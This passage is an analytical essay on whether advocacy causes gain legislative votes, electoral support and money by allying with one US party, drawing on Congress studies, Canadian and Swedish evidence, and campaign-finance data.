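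The House minority in the United States has weaker tools than a Danish opposition party. It has no regular session for questioning the president and controls little of the schedule. Elections may partly make up for this. Green and Jennings cite work by Tracy Sulkin, who found that members of Congress take up issues in office to neutralize an opponent's advantage on them. The Republicans' 2003 Medicare drug benefit looks like an example, since the Democrats owned the issue. But when the governing party takes up its rival's issue, it writes its own version of the law, which may leave out what the original supporters wanted most.

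### How often a party's priorities become law

Controlling the agenda does not guarantee that a party will enact its priorities. James Curry and Frances Lee, who develop this research in *The Limits of Party* (2020), listed what each majority party in Congress set out to do from 1985 to 2016. They drew on the leaders' opening speeches and on the bills given low numbers, such as H.R. 1, which leaders reserve for their priorities. The party got none of what it wanted on 49 percent of the 254 items and most of what it wanted on only 20 percent.

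Outright victories over the other party were much rarer. They occurred on only ten items, or 4 percent, where a majority got most of what it wanted even though most of the minority party voted against it in both chambers and none of the minority's top leaders supported it. The ten include the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the 2003 drug benefit and the 1993 voter registration law that Piven and Cloward had promoted. When a party passed something on its list, most of the other party's members voted for it in at least one chamber 79 percent of the time.

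Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, extended the list to 2020 and separated Congresses in which one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency from all the others:

| What the party got | Unified government (69 items) | Divided government (215 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| Nothing | 43% | 51% |

A clear win is more than twice as likely under unified government as under divided government. Complete failure is only somewhat less likely, at 43 percent compared with 51 percent, and that difference could be due to chance. The figures for unified government are also imprecise because they come from only five Congresses.

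Curry and Lee attribute two-thirds of the failures under unified government to disagreement within the majority party. They attribute the other third to the usual explanation, the filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Every party that won unified control in the period failed on at least one of its top priorities because of internal disagreement. For example, Republicans spent most of 2017 trying to repeal the Affordable Care Act through a procedure that needed no Democratic votes, and still lost in the Senate, 49 to 51.

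Climate policy in 2009 and 2010 is perhaps the most useful case for advocates. Democrats owned the environment as an issue, and a bill to limit emissions was among their leaders' priorities. They held the White House, 256 House seats and 59 or 60 Senate seats, one of the largest majorities in decades. But members whose constituents would bear the costs did not support the bill. So many House Democrats opposed it that it needed Republican votes to pass there. In the Senate, Democrats from coal and oil states were expected to vote no, and the bill never reached the floor.

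The filibuster probably matters more than the one-third figure suggests. In 23 percent of the failures under unified government, Congress took no formal action. Curry and Lee blamed the filibuster for such cases if news coverage showed that leaders had given up for lack of 60 votes, but leaders don't always explain why they drop a proposal. They may also leave hopeless proposals off the list.

A party can avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, which lets budget bills pass with a simple majority. Curry and Lee concluded that a party could usually pass at most one such law per Congress. Since then, each party has passed two in a single Congress, Democrats in 2021 and 2022 and Republicans after they took unified control in 2025. The Democratic laws included the Inflation Reduction Act, which passed on party-line votes and put large sums into clean energy. Roll Call (2026) quotes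 Senator John Hoeven saying that the second Republican law funded border security for the rest of President Trump's term.

These laws show that parties can now pass more on their own than the record up to 2020 implied, but only on some subjects. Senate rules keep provisions out of reconciliation if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. A party can therefore use reconciliation to pass a tax credit, but normally not a ban or a new safety rule.

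### Support from many kinds of groups

If most successful bills need votes from the other party, a cause may gain more from varied allies than from a single loyal one. In a 2020 study of lobbying in Congress, the political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz looked at the committee stage, where most bills fail. Committees were more likely to take up a bill when its supporters represented many different industries and causes. The number of groups behind a bill and the size of their campaign contributions did not have the same effect. Lorenz argues that committee chairs see varied support as a sign that a bill has a good chance of getting through the later stages.

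Lorenz's finding doesn't prove that recruiting varied allies makes a bill advance, because groups may prefer to endorse bills that already look likely to move. But it does suggest a drawback of adoption. When a cause becomes one party's priority, business groups and others that deal with both parties may withdraw their support. Adoption may therefore help a cause get onto that party's list of priorities while making it harder to win the broad support that bills usually need.

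A cause can keep its other allies when a party adopts it. The 1996 law that made it easier to keep health insurance after changing jobs dealt with an issue the Democrats owned, and it passed a Republican Congress almost unanimously. But the law was modest. Larger demands place a burden on someone, which makes it harder to hold together such a varied group of supporters.

### Multiplying the steps

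For a party home to produce a law, the party has to govern, the cause has to reach its short list of priorities, and the item has to pass. The chance of all this happening in one two-year Congress is:

chance the party governs × chance it lists the cause × chance a listed item passes

The example below uses illustrative numbers. A party can list priorities whenever it holds at least one chamber, so the table has one row for unified government and one for partial control.

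| Position of the adopting party | Chance of this position | Chance it lists the cause | Chance it gets most of what it wants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds House, Senate and presidency | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.013 |
| Holds one or both chambers, but not all three | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.019 |
| Holds neither chamber | 0.35 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.032 |

The chances of each position roughly match how often it occurred from 1985 to 2020, adjusted as if both parties had won equally often. The chances of passage come from Curry and Lee. The 0.25 chance of being listed is a guess for a cause with strong allies inside the party. For most causes it would be much lower, because majority parties listed about 16 items per Congress and far more than 16 groups want something from each party.

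The result is a chance of about 3 percent per Congress, or 15 percent over ten years if each Congress is independent of the others. Counting partial successes raises these to 8 and 35 percent. But a party can partly succeed without gaining anything for the cause. In 2018, for example, Republicans wanted a farm bill with new work requirements for people who receive food aid, but the bill they passed left those requirements out.

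A cause can probably influence the second step, being listed, more than the other two. Doubling the chance of being listed doubles the total, while doubling the chance of unified government raises it only from 3.2 to 4.5 percent if the added years replace those when the party holds neither chamber.

The calculation treats the steps as if they did not affect one another, and several of them do:

- **Parties repeat themselves.** A cause that makes the list once will probably make it again. Suppose a party lists a quarter of its causes in every Congress and never lists the rest. The listed causes would each have about a 49 percent chance of a law within ten years, and the others would have none. The average falls from 15 percent to 12.
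- **Leaders choose what to list.** They tend to favor items they expect to pass. If activists force a cause onto the list against the leaders' judgment, its chance of passage is likely to be below the average for listed items.
- **A cause can affect elections.** One that costs the party votes also lowers its chance of governing.
- **The other party reacts.** More than half of the total comes from years when the adopting party lacks full control and has to bargain. If adoption turned the other party against the cause and cut the chance of passage in those years from 0.15 to 0.05, the total would fall from 3.2 to 1.9 percent.

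The cause's gain from joining the party is the total minus its chance of winning a law without joining. If it had a 2 percent chance per Congress as an independent campaign with supporters in both parties, raising that to 3.2 percent by joining a party would add only 1.2 percentage points. If the other party reacted with hostility, joining would slightly reduce the chance of a law. For a cause that had almost no chance on its own, even a 2 percent chance would be an improvement.

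### Public opinion on a party's own issues

Egan also warns in his book that activists are especially rigid on the issues their party owns, so the party's lawmakers respond less to changes in public opinion on those issues than on others.

In an April 2012 CNN poll, 72 percent of Americans said that people earning $1 million or more should pay at least 30 percent of their income in tax. The House Republicans' budget that spring would instead have cut the top income tax rate from 35 to 25 percent. All but six of the 242 House Republicans had signed a pledge, written by the lobbying group Americans for Tax Reform, to oppose any increase in income tax rates.

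Six-term Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana was one of the few Republicans in Congress who had not signed the pledge. Egan reports that the Club for Growth, another anti-tax group, spent an estimated $1.7 million against him before that May's primary. Lugar lost to Richard Mourdock, who had signed, and Mourdock lost the general election to a Democrat in November.

An earlier study tested whether the pattern holds beyond a single issue. *Policy Preferences and Congressional Representation* (Egan 2005) used a survey of 58,373 adults to estimate opinion in each congressional district, with about 130 respondents per district. Egan matched the answers to 77 House votes from 1999 and 2000 on 20 issues to examine how much a member's vote depended on the district's opinion, after separating Democrats from Republicans.

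The results mostly fit the warning. Republicans were more likely to follow their districts on the environment and patients' rights, where voters trusted Democrats more. Democrats were more likely to follow theirs on military spending, taxes and crime, where voters trusted Republicans more. Egan interpreted this as members trying to make up for their party's weak reputation by paying closer attention to local opinion.

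There were exceptions. Members of both parties were highly responsive to their districts on abortion, gay rights and gun control, which neither party owns in Egan's sense. On education, district opinion made little difference to members' votes in either party once Egan accounted for the member's party. The test covers only one Congress, and some survey questions matched the votes only loosely.

A party with low responsiveness can still vote in line with public opinion. On 39 of the votes, Egan could also estimate what share of a member's constituents agreed with the member's vote. That share was higher for Democrats on the environment and education, and higher for Republicans on defense and the inheritance tax. Democrats paid less attention to differences between districts on the environment, but support for environmental protection was high almost everywhere, so a member who always voted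 for it would usually agree with the district without having to consult it.

Presidents generally gave a topic more time in their State of the Union addresses as more people named it the most important problem, but Green and Jennings found that this effect disappeared on the topics where the president's party had its best reputation. This separate evidence supports Egan's view that public concern influences a party less on the issues it owns. However, presidents may simply have been giving those topics so much time already that they had little room to add more.

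Whether this helps a cause depends on who supports it. Anti-tax activists benefited, because Republicans kept opposing tax increases on the rich even though most of the public favored them. A demand that is popular with voters but has few committed supporters among the party's activists is in a weaker position, because the party that owns the issue may feel little pressure to act on it. The demand's supporters might find members of the other party more receptive, since they have a poor reputation on the issue to repair.

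## Votes: at elections and in the legislature

A party that adopts a cause hopes to win votes at elections, while the cause's supporters want votes in the legislature. The party usually gains little at elections, because few voters change sides over one issue. In Congress, nearly all of the party's members can end up voting for the cause, but the cause may lose most of the votes it had in the other party.

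### Which voters respond to ownership

A party's reputation on an issue should matter little to people who don't care about the issue. Bélanger and Meguid (2005), in *Issue Salience, Issue Ownership and Issue-Based Vote Choice*, tested this with surveys from Canada's 1997 and 2000 federal elections, in which five main parties competed. Respondents said how important each issue was to them and which party would handle it best. To limit partisan bias, Bélanger and Meguid excluded each party's supporters when analyzing its vote.

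They made a separate estimate for every pairing of a party with an issue. The table counts the pairings in which people's view of who was best had a statistically detectable effect on their vote:

| Election | Pairings | Effect among people who called the issue very important | Effect among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 2000 | 30 | 18 | 9 |

Bélanger and Meguid conclude that a party's reputation on an issue affects votes only when the voter considers the issue important. That is a little too strong, since reputation also had an effect in 19 of the 55 pairings among the other voters. But those voters included people who called the issue somewhat important, so they were not all indifferent.

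The size of the difference also varied a lot. In one example, a voter who thought the right-wing Reform Party was best on social programs had a 70.5 percent chance of voting for it if the issue was less important to them, and 72.1 percent if it was very important. The difference was larger for the environment and the Liberal vote in 2000. For example, a person who thinks another party is best on the environment might have a 30 percent chance of voting Liberal. The estimates imply that coming to see the Liberals as best would raise that chance to about 50 percent if the person considered the issue very important, and would make no detectable difference otherwise. But for the left-wing New Democrats, whom slightly more people rated best on the environment, the effect was about the same whether or not voters considered the issue very important.

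Voters also have to want what the party is offering. Someone who opposes tax cuts has no reason to reward the party that is best at cutting taxes, so on such issues Bélanger and Meguid accounted for whether the voter shared the goal. The same condition applies to most causes because they demand particular policies.

A party can gain votes on an issue without improving its reputation if voters come to care more about that issue. In a French example that Bélanger and Meguid cite from other scholars, most voters already considered Jean-Marie Le Pen's National Front the best party on crime by 1995, but this probably helped Le Pen more in 2002, when crime had suddenly become a major concern.

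American voters may be harder to move. *Partisanship now trumps political parties' ownership of issues among voters* (Wright, Clifford and Simas, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,009 US adults in September 2019. Participants looked at nine headlines, each with a picture and a summary. Some participants saw six political headlines about crime, terrorism and national security, which Republicans own, and the others saw six about the environment, health care and Social Security, which Democrats own. The remaining three headlines were not about politics. Participants then chose between Donald Trump and each of four Democrats, and between the parties' candidates for the House.

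People who had read about Republican issues were more favorable to Republican candidates. The difference was slight among partisans and clear only among the 161 pure independents, who leaned toward neither party. Among these independents, it appeared only in those who knew which party had the better reputation on which issues.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had only about 80 independents. Nobody saw only neutral headlines, so the experiment can't show whether the effect came from Republican issues helping Republicans or Democratic issues helping Democrats. It also measured intentions minutes after people had read the headlines. The result for partisans is easier to believe, because few people who had already chosen a side in 2019 were likely to abandon it over six headlines.

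### What a party can expect in return

If only independents who care about an issue respond, a party gains few votes by improving its reputation on it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 voters are pure independents, and 30 of those care a great deal about the issue. If six of those 30 switch from the party's rival to the party, its share of the vote rises by 0.6 percentage points and its lead by 1.2. That could decide a close Senate race, but it would not change the result in the many House districts that one party wins easily.

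Climate change may have had a larger effect. Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate concerns are driving small but pivotal shifts in voting choices* (2024) describes an analysis in which climate opinion was one of the best predictors of how people voted in 2016 and 2020, particularly among independents. The researchers estimated that without the effect of climate opinion, the 2020 popular vote would have shifted toward Republicans by three points or more.

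That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that people's views on climate shaped their votes. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, points out that voters often take their views from the party they already support, and that this seems to have happened with climate change. Some people may have become more worried about the climate between 2016 and 2020 because they were already Democrats.

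The Green New Deal gives a better idea of the electoral reward for backing a specific demand, because it divided members of the same party. The 2019 resolution called for a rapid move to clean energy and a large program of jobs and social spending. In the House, 102 of the 232 Democrats and no Republicans endorsed it. At the next election, Democrats who had co-sponsored it had a vote share about two percentage points higher than those who had not, after adjustment for differences between their districts. Neither an endorsement from the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, nor a strong environmental voting record was similarly associated with vote share.

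Two points would be a large gain from signing a resolution, but signing may not have caused it. Members chose whether to sign, and those who expected their voters to like the plan had the most reason to sign. The comparison also can't show whether the endorsements hurt Democrats who had not signed, for example by making the whole party look more radical in swing districts.

Politicians can earn a reputation on an issue independently of their party. Kaufmann (2004), in *Disaggregating and Reexamining Issue Ownership and Voter Choice*, studied ten Senate races from 1998. The parties' reputations generally mattered as the theory predicts, but a candidate with a strong legislative record could beat an opponent on an issue that the opponent's party owned. A cause's supporters can therefore offer individual members of either party a chance to build a reputation on the issue, even when neither party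 wants to adopt their demand.

A party may not need to adopt a cause to get these benefits. The headlines in the 2019 experiment changed what people were thinking about, though neither party had changed its policy. Similarly, a party that voters trust on the environment may gain whenever pollution is in the news, even if it refuses what environmental activists most want.

This weakens the activists' position, especially if their demand would lose the party votes in some districts. They have more to bargain with if they can also deliver votes directly, as unions have done for Democrats. A party that voters distrust on the issue has even less reason to welcome attention to it, unless the party thinks it can repair its reputation.

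### How environmental votes split by party

Environmentalists once had supporters and opponents in both American parties. The League of Conservation Voters has scored members of Congress from 0 to 100 since the early 1970s, mainly on their floor votes. Karol, who later wrote *Red, Green, and Blue* on the same subject, used these scores to track the parties on environmental issues from 1969 to 2016.

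In 1969 and 1970 most members had mixed records. Democrats scored higher on average, but many from the South and West often voted against the League's position, and a fair number of Republicans from the Northeast voted for it. Both parties gave large majorities to the environmental laws that President Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed in those years. By 2015 and 2016 most members scored close to 0 or close to 100, and party almost always determined which. The change was gradual and similar in both chambers.

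The parties had also come to represent very different places. In 1971 and 1972, the average Democrat in Congress represented a district or state where the last Democratic presidential candidate had won 44.8 percent of the vote, compared with 38.7 percent for the average Republican. By 2015 and 2016, the figures were 63.3 and 40.7 percent. Republicans had gained many seats in the South and in areas that depend on energy, mining and farming. If these changes explained the split, members who represented similar voters should still have voted alike.

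One way to separate the effect of a member's party from that of constituents is to compare members who barely won. A district that a Democrat wins by a few hundred votes is, on average, much like one that a Republican wins by a few hundred, so a large difference in how the winners vote can't come from their constituents. Kim and Urpelainen (2017) applied this method to both chambers in *The Polarization of American Environmental Policy*. Their dataset, *Roll Call Votes on Environmental Issues by the U.S. Congress, 1971-2013*, covers 739 House roll calls and 499 Senate roll calls, with about 369,000 individual votes by members.

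Karol instead compared pairs of senators from the same state but different parties, as in the work on gay rights. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was about as large within these pairs as in the whole Senate, or larger in a few Congresses, and it grew in the same way. In the early 1970s, younger and better-educated members were more likely to support environmental laws, as such voters still are. By 2016, age and education predicted very little about how a member voted.

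The scores probably make the gap look wider than it is, because the League chooses which votes to count and the majority's leaders decide which bills get a vote. If the leaders mostly schedule bills that divide the parties, members who agree on other environmental questions have no chance to show it.

It is harder to say how much Republican support environmentalists lost by allying with Democrats. The League called President Gerald Ford "hopeless" in 1976 but did not formally endorse the Democrat, Jimmy Carter. It endorsed Carter in 1980 and has backed every Democratic nominee since. But by 1980 Ronald Reagan had allied with the Sagebrush Rebellion, a western movement that wanted more development of public land, and the industries that environmental laws affected most already had ties to Republicans. The parties were also moving apart on most other subjects, so environmentalists would probably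 have lost many Republicans even if they had stayed neutral.

An issue can stay prominent for decades without dividing Congress by party, at least when the parties are less polarized in general. Karol notes that Prohibition had many supporters and opponents in both parties until its repeal in 1933, although Republicans were somewhat more favorable to it.

### What one more Green seat changed in Sweden

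Sweden offers a cleaner test of whether winning seats lets a party change policy. Parties there win local council seats in proportion to their votes, so small parties often get a few. The Greens tend to do well where people care about the environment, and other parties may adopt greener policies in those places too. So simply comparing councils that have many Greens with those that have few would be misleading.

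Folke (2009), in *Shades of Brown and Green*, got around this problem by using the rules for turning votes into seats. When a party is very close to the votes it needs for another seat, chance largely decides whether it gets one. Folke compared councils where the Greens had just won such a seat with those where they had just missed it, usually counting a result as close if a shift of 0.25 percentage points of the vote would have changed it. The data came from almost 300 municipalities. Folke measured environmental policy with a magazine's yearly scores from 1993 to 2001 for what each municipality was doing, such as recycling, environmental audits and buying greener products.

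Each additional percentage point of council seats held by the Greens raised the municipality's score by about 2 percent of the maximum, if the seats came from most other parties. One seat on a 41-member council is about 2.4 percent of the total, so gaining it would raise the score by about 5 percent of the maximum.

Folke illustrates this with two rural municipalities after the 1994 election, each with a 41-member council. The Greens won 3.69 percent of the vote and two seats in Forshaga, and 3.55 percent and one seat in Årjäng. Forshaga later scored 46 percent and Årjäng 35, and the extra seat can account for about half of the difference.

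Five points is a modest change in policy, since a municipality could gain ten by running an information campaign for residents and businesses. The scores measured what councils did, not whether the air or water became cleaner. Oddly, extra seats for the Conservatives, whom voters saw as one of the least green parties, also seemed to raise the score, though that estimate changed more with the method. This result makes the exact size of the Green effect less certain.

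Extra seats for an anti-immigration party similarly reduced the number of refugees that municipalities accepted. Folke found no clear effect on local tax rates, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real effect. He reported the same pattern in the published version (2014). In *The Power of Parties* (2018), Fiva, Folke and Sørensen found that in Norway a larger left-wing party led to more property taxation, more spending on childcare and less spending on care for the elderly.

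Unlike an American cause inside a large party, the Swedish Greens had their own seats. In local politics they belonged to neither the left nor the right bloc, so they could bargain with both. Parties that governed together could also vote differently on particular questions. Folke's early calculations suggested that holding the balance between the blocs explained about a third of the Greens' influence on environmental policy. So the findings are better evidence for electing a few committed legislators than for winning a major party's support. Such a group could have similar leverage in the US House when the majority is small, but only if its members were willing to vote against their own leaders.

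### Counting votes in a 435-seat House

Suppose a cause has the support of 45 percent of the members of each party in the House. That gives it about 196 votes, 22 short of the 218 it needs if everyone votes. Party A then adopts the cause, and its support rises to 90 percent in party A but falls to 5 percent in party B. The new total depends on how many seats each party holds:

votes for the cause = 0.90 × A's seats + 0.05 × B's seats

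| A's seats | B's seats | Votes before adoption | Votes after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 | 200 | 196 | 221 |
| 218 | 217 | 196 | 207 |
| 205 | 230 | 196 | 196 |

If A holds 235 seats, the cause gains about 25 votes and has a narrow majority. If A holds 218, it controls the House, but the cause is still 11 votes short of a majority because a tenth of A's members oppose it and almost no B members support it. A needs 231 seats for the cause to have a majority. At 205 seats, the cause has about as many votes as it had before adoption, and below that it has fewer.

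These totals all fall well short of the 290 votes, two-thirds of the House, needed to override a veto. At these levels of support, A would need 316 seats to reach 290.

The result is very sensitive to how united A is and how many members of B remain:

| Support in A | Support in B | Seats A needs for 218 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 231 |
| 90% | 15% | 204 |
| 80% | 5% | 262 |

If A loses another tenth of its own members, it needs 262 seats rather than 231, a majority that parties rarely win. If the cause instead keeps an extra tenth of B's members, A needs only 204 seats, so the cause would have enough votes even with A in the minority. B's leaders could still refuse to schedule the bill.

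Support within each party varies widely in real cases. In the 2022 House vote on same-sex marriage, 19 percent of the Republicans who voted were in favor. If A held 235 seats in the example, and the cause had that level of support in B and 90 percent in A, it would get about 249 votes. The Green New Deal was endorsed by 44 percent of House Democrats and no Republicans. More Democrats might have voted for it than endorsed it, but the case shows that a cause can lose the other party's support before it has won over the party that adopted it.

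The cause's initial support in each party matters just as much. If 60 percent of each party had supported it at first, it would have had 261 votes and lost about 40 of them after adoption, even with A holding 235 seats. If it had begun with 20 percent of A and 5 percent of B, adoption would have raised its total from 57 to 221. Adoption is therefore most valuable to a cause that has little support in the other party to lose.

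Adoption also makes the cause depend on A's election results. Before adoption, replacing a member of B with a member of A made no difference on average, because both parties supported the cause equally. Afterward, each seat that changes hands shifts the cause's support by 0.85 of a vote, so if A loses 30 seats, the cause loses about 25 votes. If A loses some seats because it backs the cause, the cause loses votes that way too.

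The Senate's 60-vote threshold is a greater obstacle. With the same levels of support and 53 senators from A, the cause would have about 50 votes, up from 45 before adoption. It would need 65 senators from A to reach 60, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

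## Money: who pays whom when a cause joins a party

When a cause joins a party, its supporters usually help pay for the party's candidates, but the party rarely pays the cause's organizations. Those organizations do raise money from the party's donors, especially after the other party wins an election. The largest sums come from the government when the party is in power, and most of that money goes to the people and businesses the cause wants to help.

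### From the cause to the party's candidates

American groups give to candidates mainly through political action committees (PACs), which collect donations from members or employees and can give a federal candidate up to $5,000 per election. Since 2010 they have also used super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate with a campaign.

Labor unions have favored Democrats since before modern disclosure rules existed. Brookings' *Vital stats corporate and labor PAC spending* reports a consistently large gap between what labor PACs give the two parties. Unions gave a then-record $218 million in the 2016 election cycle, according to Truthout's *Labor sector maintains political clout as 2020 presidential campaign heats up*, and $288 million in 2023–24, according to OpenSecrets' *Interest Groups*.

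Environmental groups' political giving probably became one-sided during the 1980s. Karol found that Democrats already received an overwhelming share of the groups' contributions by the early 1990s, soon after the detailed records begin. In 2016 a newer group, Environment America, endorsed 52 Democrats and four Republicans for Congress, and none of the Republicans faced strong opposition.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun-rights group, turned toward Republicans in 1994, when a Democratic Congress narrowly passed a ten-year ban on assault weapons. In the two years before the vote, the NRA raised its contributions to Republicans by about $675,000 and cut those to Democrats by nearly $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The NRA used to be a bipartisan campaign contributor* (2018). Gun-control groups have favored Democrats for as long as records exist, but they gave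 only $81.3 million from 1989 through 2024, according to *Follow the money behind the guns debate*, an OpenSecrets email.

Abortion groups chose sides more gradually. In 1985, Michigan's main anti-abortion group backed a Democrat in a special election that would decide control of the state Senate, as Roth recounts in *Fight Over Abortion Rights In Michigan Has Become More Partisan And Secretive*. Federal records show that anti-abortion giving became steadily more partisan from 1980 to 2010. A Reuters analysis published by VOA, the US government broadcaster, covers part of the 2024 cycle.

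| Donors | Share going to the favored party | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | Democrats: about 90% (late 2010s), 87% (2023–24) | Truthout, OpenSecrets |
| Environmental groups | Democrats: overwhelming share by the early 1990s | Karol |
| NRA | Republicans: 63% (1992), 99% (2016) | Los Angeles Times |
| Gun-control groups | Democrats: nearly all (1989–2024) | *Follow the money behind the guns debate* |
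| Anti-abortion groups | Republicans: 76% (part of the 2024 cycle) | VOA |

Each percentage covers only part of the group's political spending. Labor's 87 percent covers the $77 million that unions gave to candidates and parties. They gave another $213 million to super PACs and other outside groups, but OpenSecrets leaves that money out of the party split. The NRA's 99 percent covers about $1 million in contributions to congressional candidates. In the same cycle, the NRA spent more than $35 million on its own ads and messages to members, according to MapLight's *Here are five facts about the National Rifle Association's political spending*.

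The anti-abortion figure is a share of all contributions, including those to outside groups, so Republicans probably received more than 76 percent of the money that went to candidates and parties. Anti-abortion spending is also easy to undercount. Pacific Standard's *Why Pro-Choice Groups Vastly Outspend Pro-Life Groups in Political Campaigns* points out that the main databases don't count groups that support conservative judges in general, although those judges could decide whether abortion stays legal.

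Even labor's $288 million was about 2.6 percent of the money that OpenSecrets assigned to an industry or interest in 2023–24. The FEC, which enforces federal campaign finance law, reports that corporate PACs gave incumbents $143 million in that cycle and labor PACs gave them $40 million. Money is therefore probably not why most causes get into a party. Victor (2017), in *Parties are more likely to form coalitions with groups*, found that parties tend to choose allied groups for their similarity and loyalty to the party, not for their wealth.

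### Donors who give when the other party wins

Some of a party's donors also give to causes. Tom Steyer, a hedge fund billionaire, founded and largely paid for NextGen Climate Action. Davis reported in *Reporter's Toolbox* that the group's super PAC had spent $12.5 million partway through one election cycle. This money mostly paid for campaigns to elect Democrats or defeat Republicans, which helped the party, so counting all of it as a gain for the cause would be a mistake.

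Causes seem to raise more money for themselves when their supporters feel threatened. On January 27, 2017, President Trump barred people from seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal group that does not endorse candidates, challenged the order in court the next day. It raised about $24 million online that weekend, roughly six times what it usually raised online in a year. Its membership grew from about 400,000 before the 2016 election to more than 1.8 million by mid-2018.

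Environmental groups have had similar surges. The Sierra Club roughly doubled its membership in the early 1980s, to about 350,000, while Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, James Watt, was trying to open more public land to drilling and mining. By the end of June 2016, the League of Conservation Voters' super PAC had spent little more than $100,000 on that year's elections. Four years later, near the end of Trump's first term, the League was becoming one of Joe Biden's best-funded allies. One of its executives told E&E News, in *Inside the rise of the green super PACs*, that some of the extra money came because people were "fired up".

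By contrast, the NRA's income from dues fell after it spent about $10.6 million supporting Trump in 2016, by the Los Angeles Times' count. Dues dropped from about $163 million that year to $128 million in 2017. They rose to about $170 million in 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, led to new demands for gun control.

Fundraisers can use a hostile president to show supporters exactly what they might lose. When allies govern, supporters may assume that the government will handle the problem. But none of these cases separates the effect of a threat from that of publicity, and the travel ban dominated the news for days. Abortion is an even less certain example. By the time of the 2024 analysis, two years after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, abortion-rights groups had raised $15.3 million and their opponents $3.5 million. However, abortion-rights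 groups had also outspent their opponents while that right still existed.

Lobbying can follow a different pattern from donations. McFarlane (2024) reported in *Spending on environmental lobbying on the rise during Biden administration* that environmental groups spent a record of more than $30 million lobbying the federal government in 2023, when Biden was in office. They apparently saw more point in lobbying a friendly administration. If donations to these groups rise mainly under hostile administrations, the groups need to save some of that money for the years when they can use it to change policy.

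A cause can raise money from a threat without a formal alliance with a party, as the ACLU's experience shows, but its supporters must believe that one party's victory endangers it. If neither party supports the cause, an election gives them little reason to donate.

### From government to the cause's programs

Governing parties spend more public money on the issues they own, but the groups that campaigned for the spending seldom receive it. In 2021, Democrats passed a pandemic relief law that included aid for failing pension plans run jointly by unions and employers. One plan, whose members were mostly Teamsters, received about $36 billion, roughly 125 times what all unions contributed in the 2023–24 election cycle. The plan had to use the money for pensions, so the union could not spend it on politics. In 2024, the Teamsters declined to endorse a presidential candidate.

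Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other medical care and campaigns for abortion rights, gets more than a third of its income directly from government, mostly as payment for treating patients. This income is at risk when Republicans govern. In July 2025 they passed a law to block it for a year from receiving money from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

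In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency, under Biden, awarded $20 billion to eight nonprofit organizations to finance clean energy projects. The agency terminated the grants the next year, after Trump took office.

Causes therefore give parties more campaign money than they get back. If public spending counts as a return, a cause that wants a program funded can get back far more than it gave, though not all of that spending can be credited to its donations. A cause that mainly wants to ban or permit something has no large program to fund. The NRA and the anti-abortion movement, for example, have sought laws and judges, and their supporters have mostly had to pay for that work themselves.

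### How partisan interest groups are

The groups with the strongest party ties are not typical. Meli argues in *Mobilized* that most interest groups are bipartisan and that many with a clear preference for one party still work with both. In a 2009 study of which groups joined forces on bills before Congress, the political scientists Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez found no partisan structure, because groups allied with different parties joined many of the same coalitions. MSUToday's *Special interest groups bipartisan in Congress, MSU scholar finds* quotes Grossmann's example from the health care debate, in which drug companies, unions and doctors all supported President Obama's plan.

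Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2020), in *Polarized Pluralism*, found a clearer division between left and right. They compared the positions more than 2,600 groups took on bills with the votes of 950 members of Congress on the same bills, and placed groups and members on one scale. A group that supported the bills liberal members voted for ended up near those members. Crosson later told Grossmann (2025), in *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, that the scale accounted for the positions of the groups better than those of the members, who belong to parties.

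These findings are compatible, because a union can side with Democrats on nearly every bill and still join business groups in supporting a new highway. Also, one study looks at who works together, while the other looks at whether a group's positions line up from left to right. Crosson says that groups sorted into party teams from about the 1990s and that broad coalitions have become harder to build since the 2000s, though they still work when groups build them.

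Crosson and colleagues found little conservative lean among interest groups when they counted every group equally, but a clear one when they gave more weight to groups that spent more on PAC contributions and lobbying. Most groups that lobby don't fund campaigns. Crosson and colleagues put the overlap at only about 14 or 15 percent, so campaign donations are a poor guide to how partisan interest groups are in general.

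### What a group loses by picking a side

Contributions help people get meetings. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available if the office knew that the attendees were donors. A group that stops giving to one party probably loses some of this access, which matters most when that party takes control.

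Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2022) argue in *Issue Partisanship and Incentives to Polarize* that when a group publicly sides with one party, members of the other party conclude that it opposes them and become less willing to work with it. The favored party can see that the group has lost this access, which gives it more reason to believe the group is loyal.

Parties sometimes demand such loyalty openly. In October 1994, Newt Gingrich, then the second-ranking Republican in the House, warned PACs that had not yet supported his party to expect "the two coldest years in Washington." After Republicans won the House the next month, many industries gave the party a larger share of their donations. They shifted back toward Democrats after Democrats retook the House in 2006.

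A group whose issue has become part of a party's identity can't switch back so easily. Crosson told Grossmann that groups working on less partisan issues could donate to one party and otherwise stick to their own concerns, while groups working on more partisan issues tended to both give money and support the party on unrelated issues. Crosson has also heard of parties warning groups that the groups' priorities would suffer if they kept working with the other side, but says this is hard to test.

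Taking positions on unrelated issues can drive away supporters. In an example from the 2022 chapter, a gun owners' group opposes abortion to please a conservative party and loses gun owners who disagree. A group's political donations can also drive away its own donors. PoliSciData's *Partisanship Limits Interest Group PAC Donations* summarizes research on PACs that give to politicians mainly to gain access and depend on voluntary donations, often from employees. Donors held back when the PAC gave to the party they opposed.

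Staying neutral can therefore also cost a cause money. A cause that gives only to Democrats could lose many donors if half of them are Republicans. But if nearly all of its donors are already Democrats, it might lose more donors by giving to a few helpful Republicans.

### When a party's donors oppose the cause

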